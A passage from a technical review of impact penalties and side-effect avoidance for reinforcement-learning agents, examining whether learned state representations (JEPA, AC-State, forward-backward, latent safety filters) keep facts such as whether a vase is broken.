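A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a world model that avoids reconstruction by having the latent predict only its own next value. Designers usually add a loss term, such as SIGReg, that keeps the latents spread out so that the encoder can't give every image the same latent. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some systems an encoder can minimize the training loss, even with this term, while dropping every unstable mode. An unstable mode is a direction in which a small deviation grows unless a controller corrects it. Similarly, in the vase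 grid, a latent that holds only the robot's position predicts its own next value perfectly and varies from square to square, so leaving out the reward doesn't by itself make the latent include the vase.

An inverse dynamics model predicts the agent's action from the latents before and after it, so the encoder must keep whatever reveals the action. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) uses this prediction as its only safeguard against collapse. In toy worlds of moving dots, the number of dimensions the latent used matched the number of directions the agent controlled (4, 2, 2 and 6 in the four versions), and the latent left out a dot that moved on its own.

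One-step prediction still doesn't require the representation to include the vase. In the 3×3 grid, the robot's old and new positions are as informative about its move as the full states are, whether the vase is whole or broken. Ivashkov and colleagues' measurements suggest that representations learned in real training can be weak at capturing objects the agent affects only indirectly. The team tested how well a linear readout or a small neural network could recover physical facts from the latents, with 1 as a perfect score.

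| Fact | One-step inverse, linear | SIGReg, linear | One-step inverse, network | SIGReg, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the pusher | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| Position of the pushed block | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| Orientation of the pushed block | 0.664 | 0.931 | 0.882 | 0.987 |
| Position of a cube handled by a gripper | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

The latent loses the most information about the block's orientation, perhaps because the block turns only while the pusher touches it, and most actions are easy to identify without knowing the orientation. The cube shows that indirect control doesn't always lead to such a loss. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their latent may discard information that later tasks need if that information is irrelevant to the training actions. They consider this a feature, but it would be a fault in a latent used for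 an impact penalty.

Predicting over several steps helps. Lamb and colleagues' method, AC-State, trains a model to predict the first action taken between times t and t + k from the latents at those two times. Among the encoders that allow equally good predictions, it selects the one with the fewest distinct outputs. Suppose the robot starts at middle-left with the vase whole and is back there two moves later. The robot's first move was into the center if the vase is now broken, and not into the center if the vase is still whole. The encoder must therefore keep the vase's condition for the model to predict the first action as well as possible.

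The theory divides the world into a control-endogenous part, which changes deterministically with the agent's actions, and an exogenous part, which changes independently of them. Lamb and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, AC-State finds exactly the control-endogenous part. On the robot arm, it recovered all nine positions from 14,000 samples, while a one-step inverse model merged three of them. In a world of nine mazes, each with its own agent, AC-State found the position of one agent almost perfectly from 3,000 samples and left out the other eight.

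RR would be easy to compute from AC-State's output, which is a finite list of states with counts of the transitions between them. A designer could use those counts to calculate how reachable each state is from every other, or draw a random auxiliary reward for each state and compute AUP by planning.

Errors in the encoder would matter, though. Suppose it labels 1 in 100 images of a broken vase as whole. The counts then give a 1% chance at each step that a broken vase repairs itself. Under undiscounted RR, a robot that waits long enough is certain to reach the whole-vase states, so the penalty for breaking the vase falls to 0. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the robot gets only about 8% credit for reaching them, so most of the penalty remains.

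### Irreversible changes and the guarantees

AC-State's proof assumes that the agent can get from any control-endogenous state to any other within a bounded number of steps, D. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes environments with irreversible changes, such as a robot getting permanently stuck or damaged. It also excludes the broken vase. They also assume a finite set of states, which they think makes problems with many objects infeasible. For both reasons, the theorem doesn't cover a cluttered room with breakable objects, where side effects are most likely.

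The assumption also affects the data. A robot on the 3×3 grid that picks its moves at random, and stays in place when it runs into a wall, breaks the vase after 10 moves on average. In a single log of 14,000 steps, the vase would be whole in about ten. The proof requires the data-collecting policy to keep visiting every state in the long run, but this policy stops visiting almost half of them once the vase breaks.

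Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found gaps in the proof even where every change is reversible. In a four-state example with D = 3, AC-State merges two states although the agent can control which of them it ends up in, because telling them apart requires looking four steps ahead. They show that looking 2D² + D steps ahead is enough unless the environment is periodic, meaning that the agent can return to a state only at fixed intervals. Adding a term for predicting the next latent state fixes the periodic case. In a periodic maze, their corrected method learned a usable encoder in 19 of 20 training runs, compared with 1 of 20 for AC-State. But they still assume that D is finite, which is false when the agent can break a vase that nobody can repair.

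The core of the argument may survive without that assumption, though neither paper proves that it does. Levine and colleagues call a state c a witness for states a and b if the agent can get from c to a, and from c to b, in exactly the same number of steps. If c is the witness with the fewest steps, no first move from c can lead toward both a and b, because the state after that move would be a witness one step closer. An encoder that merges a and b therefore predicts first moves worse than one that keeps them apart. This step doesn't require a way back from b to a. It does require a witness, which exists in the vase grid because the robot can stand still, and data that include many episodes starting with the vase whole.

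Even with such a proof, a robot would need data in which vases break to learn that it can break them, and somebody would have to supply that data. This is easy in a simulator, but in a home it means repeatedly doing the harm that the robot is supposed to learn to avoid. If the data never shows the robot affecting something, such as a sleeping cat, training doesn't push the encoder to represent it, just as training didn't push AC-State to represent the other eight maze agents.

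Toso and colleagues give a different kind of guarantee, for a method that reconstructs all H actions in a sequence from the first and last latents. They prove that for linear systems, if the reconstruction is exact and the actions in the data vary enough, the encoder keeps every direction in which the agent can move the state within H steps. The theorem doesn't assume that all states can reach each other, but linear systems don't have irreversible changes like a broken vase. If an agent can push a linear system away from the course it would have taken without the agent, it can also push it back, provided its actions can be large enough.

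Exact reconstruction also requires the latent to have at least as many dimensions as there are numbers in the action sequence, which would be 350 for an arm with seven motors and a horizon of 50 steps. Toso and colleagues therefore treat the objective as a soft incentive in practice.

Action reconstruction improved control in the experiments. On CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, a standard feedback controller derived from the learned model succeeded in 0% of trials with SIGReg and 100% with action reconstruction. A simulated two-legged walker covered an average of 9.15 m with action reconstruction, at most 0.66 m with SIGReg, and 14.43 m when planning used the true dynamics. But planners that search over action sequences succeeded in 90 to 100% of CartPole trials even with the SIGReg models, so those latents still held some information about the pole. The feedback controller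 failed with SIGReg because it needs an accurate linear approximation near the upright position.

### One representation for many auxiliary goals

AUP needs an optimal Q-function for each auxiliary reward, and in SafeLife the agents did poorly with more than two. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) offers a way to get the Q-functions for many rewards from a single training run. The method uses the successor measure M, which is the expected discounted time that an agent following a certain policy will spend in each state-action pair. For a fixed policy, the Q-value for any reward is the sum of that reward over all state-action pairs, weighted by M. An agent that has learned M for the right policies therefore doesn't have to learn a separate Q-function for each reward.

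The forward-backward (FB) representation approximates M with two networks, each of which outputs d numbers. F(s, a, z) describes where the agent is heading from s and a under a policy labeled z, and B(s′, a′) describes how the agent can get to s′ and a′. Training adjusts them until the product F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′, a′), the sum of the products of matching entries, gives the successor measure relative to how often s′ and a′ occur in the data. The policy labeled z takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. For a reward r that someone specifies later, the label is

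z_r = E[ r(s, a) B(s, a) ],

averaged over the training data. Touati and Ollivier prove that, if training is perfect, this policy is optimal for r and its Q-value is F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r. The AUP penalty for n auxiliary rewards, with labels z₁ to zₙ, becomes

(1/n) · Σ |F(s, a, zᵢ)ᵀzᵢ − F(s, no-op, zᵢ)ᵀzᵢ|,

and adding another reward costs one more average. For RR, the designer would use a reward for being in one particular state y. If the agent can remain in y once it gets there, multiplying the value by 1 − γ turns it into a discounted reachability.

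Someone who thinks of the vase only after training could add it then. In their maze experiments, Touati and Ollivier specified forbidden squares after training by subtracting those squares' B vectors from the target's, and the agents reached the target while avoiding the forbidden squares.

The number d limits which goals the representation can express. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact representation exists if d is as large as the number of state-action pairs, and Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that d can't be smaller. The 3×3 grid has 17 states and 5 actions, so d must be at least 85. Ten lamps in the room raise that minimum to 87,040. If d is smaller than the minimum, the error in the optimal Q-values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. In practice, according to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration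 for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the optimality guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features, and the method uses those features to approximate any other reward as closely as it can.

Suppose B has come to depend only on the robot's position. The "vase intact" reward then becomes its average for each square. This average is 0 at the center and q on the edge, where q is the share of the data in which the vase was intact. When the robot enters the center, it loses one step of that average reward, so the penalty is q. That is at most 1, while the correct value is 10.

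How likely that is depends on what a representation with a small d keeps first. Touati and Ollivier expect it to favor long-range behavior and blur local detail. In a discrete maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped next to its goal, and a larger d corrected this. This bias may help the representation capture lasting harms. With γ = 0.9, a fact that stays the same forever counts up to ten times as much in the successor measure as one that changes at random every step, and a vase's condition rarely changes. But most of the furniture is just as permanent, and the same d numbers have to represent it too.

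Successors to FB have done more to improve its training than to remove this limit. In FB, the policies depend on F and F depends on the policies, which makes it hard to tell whether training converges. Zheng and colleagues avoid this circular dependence by learning the successor measure of the fixed policy that collected the data. This raised performance on new rewards by an average of 24% across ten control domains. With this change, AUP would compare what the agent can expect under the data-collecting policy with and without the action, instead of the best it could achieve. If that policy moves at random on the vase grid, the penalty for breaking the vase is about 5, which is half its usual size but still large enough to protect the vase.

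*BFM-Zero* (2025) uses FB to control a humanoid robot, which can pursue new rewards or imitate new movements without further training. Its training also uses recordings of human motion, so the result reflects more than the physics of the environment. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls even ordinary FB only "pseudo reward-free", because training has to sample labels z, and each label stands for a reward. FB therefore gets less training on rewards that the sampled labels rarely represent.

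### Learning irreversibility from the order of events

Events that always happen in the same order are evidence of a change that can't be undone. A log will show a whole vase followed by a broken one but never the reverse, whereas a robot moves from left to right about as often as from right to left. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman et al., 2019) uses this to train a network that assigns each state a number. Training makes the number rise as much as possible from one step to the next while an agent acts at random, with a term that keeps the numbers from growing without limit. Reversible movement can't make the number rise on average, because every gain is lost on the way back.

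In a 7×7 grid containing vases, the number stayed roughly constant while the agent walked around, but it rose by about the same amount each time the agent broke a vase, so the network had in effect learned to count broken vases. Under RR, by contrast, each further broken vase adds a smaller penalty than the last. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the number rose when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

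Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, train a classifier to tell which of two observations from the same run came first. If the classifier gives a probability near 1 that the state after an action comes later than the state before it, the action is probably irreversible. They use this score either as a penalty during learning or to reject actions that score above a threshold. With the penalty as its only signal, an agent learned to balance the pole in CartPole, because letting the pole fall is irreversible. In a small world where walking on grass spoils it, their agents took a stone path to the goal and left the grass intact.

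Neither method needs auxiliary goals, a table of reachabilities or a reward, but both depend on their input. The classifier can do no better than chance on a latent that merges the two vase states, so it needs its own encoder for the observations. The scores also depend on which agent collected the data. A random agent knocks over many chairs and picks up few, so a fallen chair looks almost as permanent as a broken vase.

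The order of events doesn't show who caused them either. A person eating sushi is as irreversible as a robot breaking a vase, so a designer would have to subtract the score for doing nothing. And like unreachability, a score that only measures whether an action is reversible doesn't measure how much damage it does.

### The cost of keeping everything

Keeping every controllable detail takes up capacity that the task could use. Giving the penalty its own encoder partly avoids this problem, and Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) test such an arrangement for safety filters in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. The other objection is that the penalty starts to apply to changes nobody cares about, and a separate encoder doesn't help with that.

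The 3×3 grid shows how serious that can be. Suppose the robot's wheels leave a permanent but harmless scuff on every square it enters, and the representation records all of them. From the start, the robot can reach 712 combinations of scuffs, position and vase condition. After taking the straight path through the vase, it can still reach 384 of them. After the detour, which crosses twice as many new squares, it can reach only 106. Undiscounted RR, averaged over the 712 states and summed along the route, is 0.46 for breaking the vase and 0.85 for going around it. The robot breaks the vase at every β at which it moves at all.

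Other penalties in this family have the same problem. If a designer draws a random auxiliary reward for each of the 712 states, the robot loses more of its best options on the detour than on the straight path. A learned arrow of time that weights all irreversible events equally counts four on the detour (four scuffs) and three on the straight path (two scuffs and a broken vase). Treating all states alike is therefore a strong assumption about what matters. For example, under the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues, most possible future tasks in this room would be about particular patterns of scuffs.

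Weights solve the problem easily, but somebody has to decide that vases matter and scuffs don't. If the penalty compares only whether the robot can still reach some state with the vase whole and some state with it broken, the penalty is 1/2 for entering the center and zero for the detour. Touati and Ollivier's advice for large environments also requires someone to choose what matters. If designers know which features future rewards will depend on, they can train B on those features alone and keep the guarantee for all rewards that use them. In Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier chose the agent's position on the screen. A designer who made that choice for the delivery robot would remove the vase from the representation by hand.

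Defenders of the complete representation can answer that it lets people make this judgment after training, when they set the weights. If people notice that the penalty gives too little weight to vases or too much to scuffs, they can change a weight and recompute the penalty, whereas they can only recover a merged distinction by retraining the encoder on data that show it. This is a real advantage when the encoder has the capacity to keep everything the agent has affected. When the room holds too many objects for AC-State's finite list or FB's d numbers, training determines which ones the encoder keeps before anyone has set a weight.

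## The view that people must say what the representation should keep

The example of the scuffed floor showed that somebody has to decide that vases matter more than scuffs. According to a fourth view, people have to make that decision before training the encoder, because no measure of how much the world changed can determine which changes matter.

### Why a measure of change isn't enough

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes of equal length. On one it breaks a vase, and on the other its wheels leave a permanent scuff on the floor. Swapping the labels "broken" and "scuffed" in the robot's model, along with the two routes, would leave every transition and reward unchanged. RR and any other measure that depends only on the transitions therefore give both routes the same penalty. Random auxiliary rewards favor one route only by chance. If an encoder has room for only one of the two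 facts, nothing in the transitions or rewards favors keeping the one about the vase.

Lindner and colleagues make a similar point with a chemical plant. An AI system gets a reward for production and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The reaction with the least waste per unit of product may release mostly toxic waste, while another releases only harmless gases such as oxygen. The penalty favors the toxic reaction. Changing the penalty's weight, β, doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one lets it release toxic waste. The same penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

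Lindner and colleagues argue that designers must make value judgments throughout the design of an impact penalty. The baseline should let the agent close a door that it opened when leaving, but shouldn't let it put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to know which changes are the purpose of the task, and they suggest giving it a causal graph for this. The deviation measure also has to separate good changes from bad ones. Designers can express such judgments in the value functions of the value-difference formula, but Lindner and colleagues consider it an open problem how to write those functions without repeating the mistakes people make when writing rewards.

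### Choosing the variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, let people choose what to compare. Their AI maximizes u − μR, where u scores the task, R measures impact and μ sets its weight. R compares the world in which someone switched the AI on, called X, with the world in which nobody did, called ¬X. Physically these worlds always differ, if only in the positions of atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore choose a long list of variables and treat two worlds as the same if every variable on the list matches. The list is a state abstraction, and each group of matching worlds is a fiber. One version of the penalty is

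R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|,

where V_w stands for the values of all the variables in world w.

Merging is necessary because an exact description of a world includes whether the AI is running. Every exact world therefore has probability zero under X or under ¬X, and comparing the two probabilities doesn't measure importance. For the same reason, the list must leave out anything too closely tied to the AI being on, such as its own electricity use. It can include the electricity use of a whole county if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise.

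Armstrong and Levinstein's examples of variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Few people care about Io's rotation for its own sake. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of such variables, as varied as possible, so that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. The variables don't need careful definitions. "The stock exchange" can mean the signal on a particular wire.

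A list of this kind may cover a takeover but not a broken vase. Suppose a robot is certain to break a vase and everything else is predictable. Then R is 1 if the vase's condition is on the list and 0 if it isn't. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021) therefore say in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* that the coarse properties must be ones people care about.

Adding variables can also weaken the formula. Suppose the list contains the vase and 30 unrelated facts, each as likely to be true as false. Every complete set of values has a probability of at most one in a billion, so R for breaking the vase falls to about one in a billion. Comparing the variables one at a time would bring R back to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as one option, but the example shows that a longer list needs a suitable way of combining its entries.

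### Asking which features may change

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh have the agent ask its user which features of the state it may change. They call a feature free if the agent knows it may change it, locked if it knows it may not, and unknown if it doesn't know. Until the user says otherwise, the agent considers only plans that leave unknown features unchanged, as if they were locked.

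In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Every other route requires opening a door, and the faster ones also require moving a box. The algorithm finds the best permitted plan for different combinations of answers about which features the robot may change. A feature is worth asking about only if one of these plans would change it. This leaves the carpet, one door and two boxes, and rules out questions about another door and a third box. If the user will answer questions about only k features, the agent chooses the set with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose, under any possible true answers, by asking about that set instead of another.

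The researchers tested the method over 1,500 trials on a 6×6 grid with ten carpets in random places. It found queries as good as those from exhaustive search, and it found them faster. A greedy shortcut did well when k was small but fell behind as k grew.

This means the user has to foresee less. In the 3×3 vase grid, the owner doesn't have to think of the vase in advance, because a robot with the vase among its features takes the detour by default or asks whether it may break the vase. But Zhang, Durfee and Singh assume that the agent knows the complete model, including every feature. If the robot's state holds only its position, which is a free feature, the straight path changes no locked or unknown feature, so the robot drives through the vase without asking.

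Scuffs cause the opposite problem. If the state records a scuff for each square, every route changes an unknown feature, and the robot can't move until it has asked. When the user feels the same about all scuffs, the robot can treat them as one feature and ask once. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, aims to minimize the number of questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

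### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

People also reveal preferences without answering questions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that a robot usually enters a place people have already arranged to suit themselves. If a vase is intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it.

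A made-up calculation shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase has a 10% chance of breaking it each day, and a person who does care never breaks it. If the person doesn't care, the chance that the vase is still whole after 30 days is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The robot is therefore about 24 times as likely to find it whole if the person cares. If the robot's description leaves out the vase, the robot finds the same state whether or not the person cares, so it learns nothing about which is true.

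Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), generalizes this reasoning. It considers all the ways a person could have acted before the robot arrived, and looks for the reward weights θ that make the observed state s₀ most probable:

θ∗ = argmax over θ of Σ p(past, s₀ | θ),

with the sum running over possible pasts. The model assumes that the person usually picks the best action when it is much better than the others and chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good. The robot then plans with the inferred reward plus a weighted copy of its task reward.

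The tests compared RLSP with the task reward alone, a penalty on any change in the features, and undiscounted RR. For these results, the robot knew where the person had started.

| Method | Vase on the person's route | Moving toy train | Unstated task: picking apples | Unstated task: replacing the train's battery | Vase far from the person's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
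| Penalty on changed features | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Undiscounted RR | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| RLSP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The toy train moves constantly, so the penalty on changed features leads the robot to break it immediately to keep it in place. RLSP puts no weight on the train's location, because a preference about location wouldn't help explain the state the robot started in. By the same logic, a floor already covered in scuffs would suggest that people don't mind more scuffs.

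RLSP fails in the last column because no sensible route would have taken the person near that vase, so its survival doesn't show that the person cared about it. The inferred weight is therefore close to zero, and the robot breaks the vase. When the researchers had the robot assume that the person could have started anywhere, it avoided the vase. Shah and colleagues also note that RLSP wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because human effort didn't put it there.

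The researchers wrote the features by hand, including one for the number of broken vases. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced these features with a learned encoder and used learned models to simulate actions backwards. Their agent could reproduce a particular movement skill in a physics simulator after seeing one state from that skill. This is progress toward realistic environments, but the encoder now limits which preferences the agent can infer.

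### Learning a penalty from feedback

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, start with an agent that knows its task but nothing about side effects. The agent collects feedback on its actions, trains a model to predict a penalty for each state and action, and plans again. The task keeps priority, so the agent may reduce side effects only within the slack, the amount of expected task reward the user is willing to give up. If side effects are avoidable, the smallest slack sufficient to avoid them is the difference in expected task reward between the best plan overall and the best plan that uses no harmful action.

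They compared several kinds of feedback. A person can give exact penalties for randomly chosen actions, approve or reject those actions, correct the agent as it works, or demonstrate the task. The agent can also explore in a simulator that reports penalties. In one test domain, the agent pushes a box across a 15×15 grid, with a penalty of 10 on surfaces the box damages severely and 5 on surfaces it damages mildly. In the other, the agent drives a car that splashes water if it crosses puddles at high speed, with a penalty of 10 if pedestrians are near and 5 if they are not. Each domain had five layouts, and the results are averages over 100 trials.

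Corrections needed the least feedback. Exact penalties and strict approval, which rejects even mild harm, reduced side effects considerably after 500 queries, out of a maximum of 7,000. Demonstrations were less reliable because they give no information about states the person never visits. The researchers also tried a penalty modeled on Krakovna and colleagues' formula, using a learned model of the harms to calculate the deviation. This penalty did poorly at every query budget. With a perfect model of the harms, an agent using the same formula sometimes did almost as well as one that knew every side effect in advance, so the main obstacle was the lack of knowledge about the harms.

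Saisubramanian and colleagues then removed the features that mattered from the agents' state representations. The box-pushing agent learned penalties only from whether it was pushing the box, and the driving agent only from its speed. The feedback became inconsistent, since the same description received a penalty on one occasion and none on another. They report that this inconsistency impaired learning in both domains.

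If a fifth of the recorded pushes crossed a rug at a penalty of 10 each and the rest were harmless, the best single prediction is a penalty of 2 for every push. Ten pushes straight over the rug then get a total penalty of 20, while a clean detour of 14 pushes gets 28. The penalty therefore steers the robot onto the rug, and more feedback only makes the estimate of 2 more precise. Since the robot knows its position, it could instead learn a separate penalty for each square, but that works only until someone moves the rug.

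*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) makes better use of people's time than earlier work by letting a robot choose both which states to ask about and the format of the question. The robot can request approval, corrections, rankings or demonstrations, ask how severe a harm is, or track where the person is looking. It groups states with similar features and asks more often about groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. To choose a format, it weighs how informative each has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to answer, with a bonus for formats it has rarely tried. In simulations of four domains, the method learned from relatively few queries. But because the robot groups states by their features, it can't direct a question at a difference between two states that those features leave out.

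### Changing the room instead

If the agent can't represent the harm, a person can still make it less likely by changing the environment. The 2020 survey described this approach, called environment shaping, in general terms, and the 2022 paper turned it into an algorithm. The agent shows a person sample runs of its plan. The person estimates the damage and picks the change to the room that prevents the most harm after subtracting the cost of making the change. The agent then plans again.

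In the box-pushing test, the person could choose among 24 changes, such as covering the rug, removing it or moving a vase into a corner. The penalty was 5 for each side effect and 1 for moving the vase. After seeing at most five runs, the person could pick a change that prevented all the side effects. In a driving test with potholes, trying every option prevented the damage after ten runs, while trying only four options reduced it. The feedback method failed in both tests, partly because the agents' features were too limited.

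A coarse representation sometimes helps. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that the agent's plan stays the same if the person changes only things that don't affect it. If a robot represents only position, its owner can put the vase on a shelf without changing the robot's deliveries, but the owner still has to notice that the vase is in danger.

### Counting what others can still do

An agent that preserves only its own abilities may harm people whose needs differ from its own. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, therefore add the expected future returns of others to the agent's reward. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives

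α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′),

where r₁ is its own reward and V ranges over value functions that other people might have, with probabilities P(V). The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent cares about itself and about others. In a variant that only discourages harm, V(s′) can't count for more than the value of the starting state.

They tested this in a simulated kitchen against two other agents. One had no extra reward, and the other imagined doing the next cook's task itself, following Krakovna and colleagues' future-task idea. In each pair of numbers below, the first is how many extra steps the agent took, and the second is the effect on the next cook's steps.

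| Method | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0, can't cook | 0, can't cook | 0, can't cook | 0, 0 |
| Imagines itself as the next cook | 1, 0 | 1, can't cook | 1, 1 more | 1, 2 fewer |
| Counts the next cook's return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 fewer |

In the peanut test, the next cook has an allergy. An agent that imagines itself in the kitchen takes one step to clean up, but only the considerate agent takes the two steps needed to disinfect. In the salt test, a tall agent leaves the shaker on a shelf that the next cook takes longer to reach.

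This addresses harms that don't hurt the agent, like the solvent in the drain. But someone has to supply the value functions, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that wrong ones could lead the agent to ignore others or even harm them. Each value function V also depends on the agent's state. If that state doesn't record peanut residue, V(s′) is the same for a contaminated kitchen and a clean one, however well the designer understands allergies.

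### How much people would have to name

Feedback covers only harms that somebody foresees or notices. The 2022 feedback method handles harms that appear right after an action and always follow from it, such as dirt on a rug. If an action causes solvent to reach a well months later, nobody sees the harm in time to reject the action. General penalties were supposed to work without people identifying each harm, and even Armstrong and Levinstein, who let people choose the variables, accept that nobody can define the negative impacts ahead of time. Turner, who thinks a penalty doesn't need knowledge of human values, wrote in his 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* that impact "isn't about a list of variables."

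Defenders can reply that people only have to list the facts that must stay distinguishable, which is a much shorter list than one of bad acts. For example, "the vase is whole" covers driving into the vase, shaking its table and snagging it with a cable. Thirty yes-or-no facts can distinguish about a billion kinds of situation. People also don't have to decide in advance whether a change would be good or bad, because an agent that can represent the change can ask about it later. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent ask when the impact penalty is high, but a change can't raise the penalty if the encoder has merged the outcomes with and without it.

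The reply makes the task smaller, but people will still leave things out. The makers of the vacuum cleaner that caught people's hair would have had to realize that some customers lie on the floor. Few people would think to list oxygen. A designer can allow for this by listing broad categories and adding facts of doubtful importance, but a long list suits an agent that can ask questions more than one whose penalty averages over states. Under unweighted RR, a list with many minor facts, such as scuffs, can give breaking the vase a lower penalty than going around it. If the agent asks before changing anything unknown, the same list leads to some extra questions.

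Someone who names a fact that a learned representation should keep must also train the encoder to keep it, for example by having it predict a sensor reading or by using labeled examples of the harm. If the harm is rare, there may be few examples to label.

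## Evidence on whether trained representations keep safety-relevant facts

The four views disagree partly about how often trained encoders give a whole vase and a broken one the same representation, a factual question that only experiments can settle.

A direct test would train an encoder on a task reward, compute RR or AUP on its latent representation, and count the side effects. No such published test is known as of November 2026. The closest is Turner and colleagues' SafeLife experiment, but its encoder learned from random exploration rather than from the game's score.

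The closest evidence comes from latent safety filters, which check each action a robot is about to take and replace those predicted to lead to a failure. Their task is easier than an impact penalty's because people label the failures in advance, whereas a general penalty has to respond to harms nobody has named. Their world models are also less likely to discard information that doesn't affect the reward, because they learn mostly by predicting images or latents. A fact missing from these models' latents is therefore unlikely to be in latents trained on reward, but training on reward might remove even facts that these models keep.

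### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) set out the design in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They first train a world model on recorded observations and actions. They then train a classifier ℓ that takes a latent and gives a positive number if the situation is safe and a negative number if it is a failure. From these two parts they compute a safety value,

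V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] },

where z′ is the next latent that the world model predicts. V(z) is the lowest safety score the robot can expect to meet from z onward if it does its best. A negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid a failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent. If V is too low there, the robot takes the safest available action instead.

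In the 3×3 grid, suppose people label every state with a broken vase as a failure. If the latent includes the vase, V is negative once the vase is broken and positive while it is whole, because the robot can always stay put. The filter therefore blocks the move into the center.

With a position-only latent, the classifier gives one answer per square. The center is always a failure, because the robot can't be there without having broken the vase. The edge squares are safe in most of the data if the vase was usually whole. The filter then blocks the move into the center, even after the vase has broken. Undiscounted RR on the same latent is zero. Merging states that differ only in whether the vase is broken can thus make a filter too cautious but make a penalty miss the harm, because only the filter is trained on labels.

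### Latents that kept the danger

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the latent filter on a simulated car that moves at a fixed speed and must avoid a circular obstacle. They trained the world model on 2,000 random drives, each recorded as small camera images and the car's heading. For comparison, they trained a second filter on the car's true position and heading. They started both filters from 250 states in which an exact controller could guarantee safety. The latent filter kept the car safe in 240 of these cases, and the filter with the true state did so in 246.

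This is a good result for learned latents, but the safety-relevant fact was easy to keep. The obstacle never moved, so the car's position and heading were enough to determine the danger, and almost any encoder trained to control a car would keep both.

The second test is closer to a side effect. A simulated arm must lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch and tilt the red blocks but must not topple them. In 50 attempts, the unfiltered agent toppled a red block 36% of the time. With the filter, this fell to 20%, and the share of successful lifts without an accident rose from 64% to 80%. In one recorded accident, the filter's V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they were down.

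The latent must therefore have held much information about the red blocks. But the agent's reward included a penalty for toppling them, and the researchers trained the failure classifier together with the world model. So the experiment can't show whether the latent would have kept this information if neither the reward nor the failure labels had depended on the blocks.

A third test, on a real robot arm, avoids that problem. The arm has to pick up an open bag of candy without spilling any. The encoder was DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that other researchers had trained without any robot task, and the team left it unchanged. It turned each camera image into 98,304 numbers (256 × 384). People labeled the spills by hand, and the classifier learned from those labels afterwards. The team then applied the filter to a control policy they had deliberately trained on bad grasps, which often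 spilled about 85% of the bag when unfiltered. Some filtered runs still spilled candy, but all but one of those lost less than 5%.

So a large general-purpose representation can keep facts that matter for safety even if no one trained it to keep them. This supports the view that a representation should keep as much as possible. It is weaker evidence about an encoder that outputs only a few hundred numbers and has to leave some facts out.

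### What the training data never showed

A penalty can be wrong even when the latent includes the right objects, if the world model predicts their behavior badly. Nakamura and colleagues retrained the car's world model on drives that only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter treated a state as doomed if the car could escape only by turning right. This error made the filter too cautious, because the model was missing an escape route.

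A model that leaves out a danger can also predict safe outcomes for dangerous actions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, gave the car a second forbidden region that never appeared in the training drives. For a drive into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions marks dangerous actions as safe.

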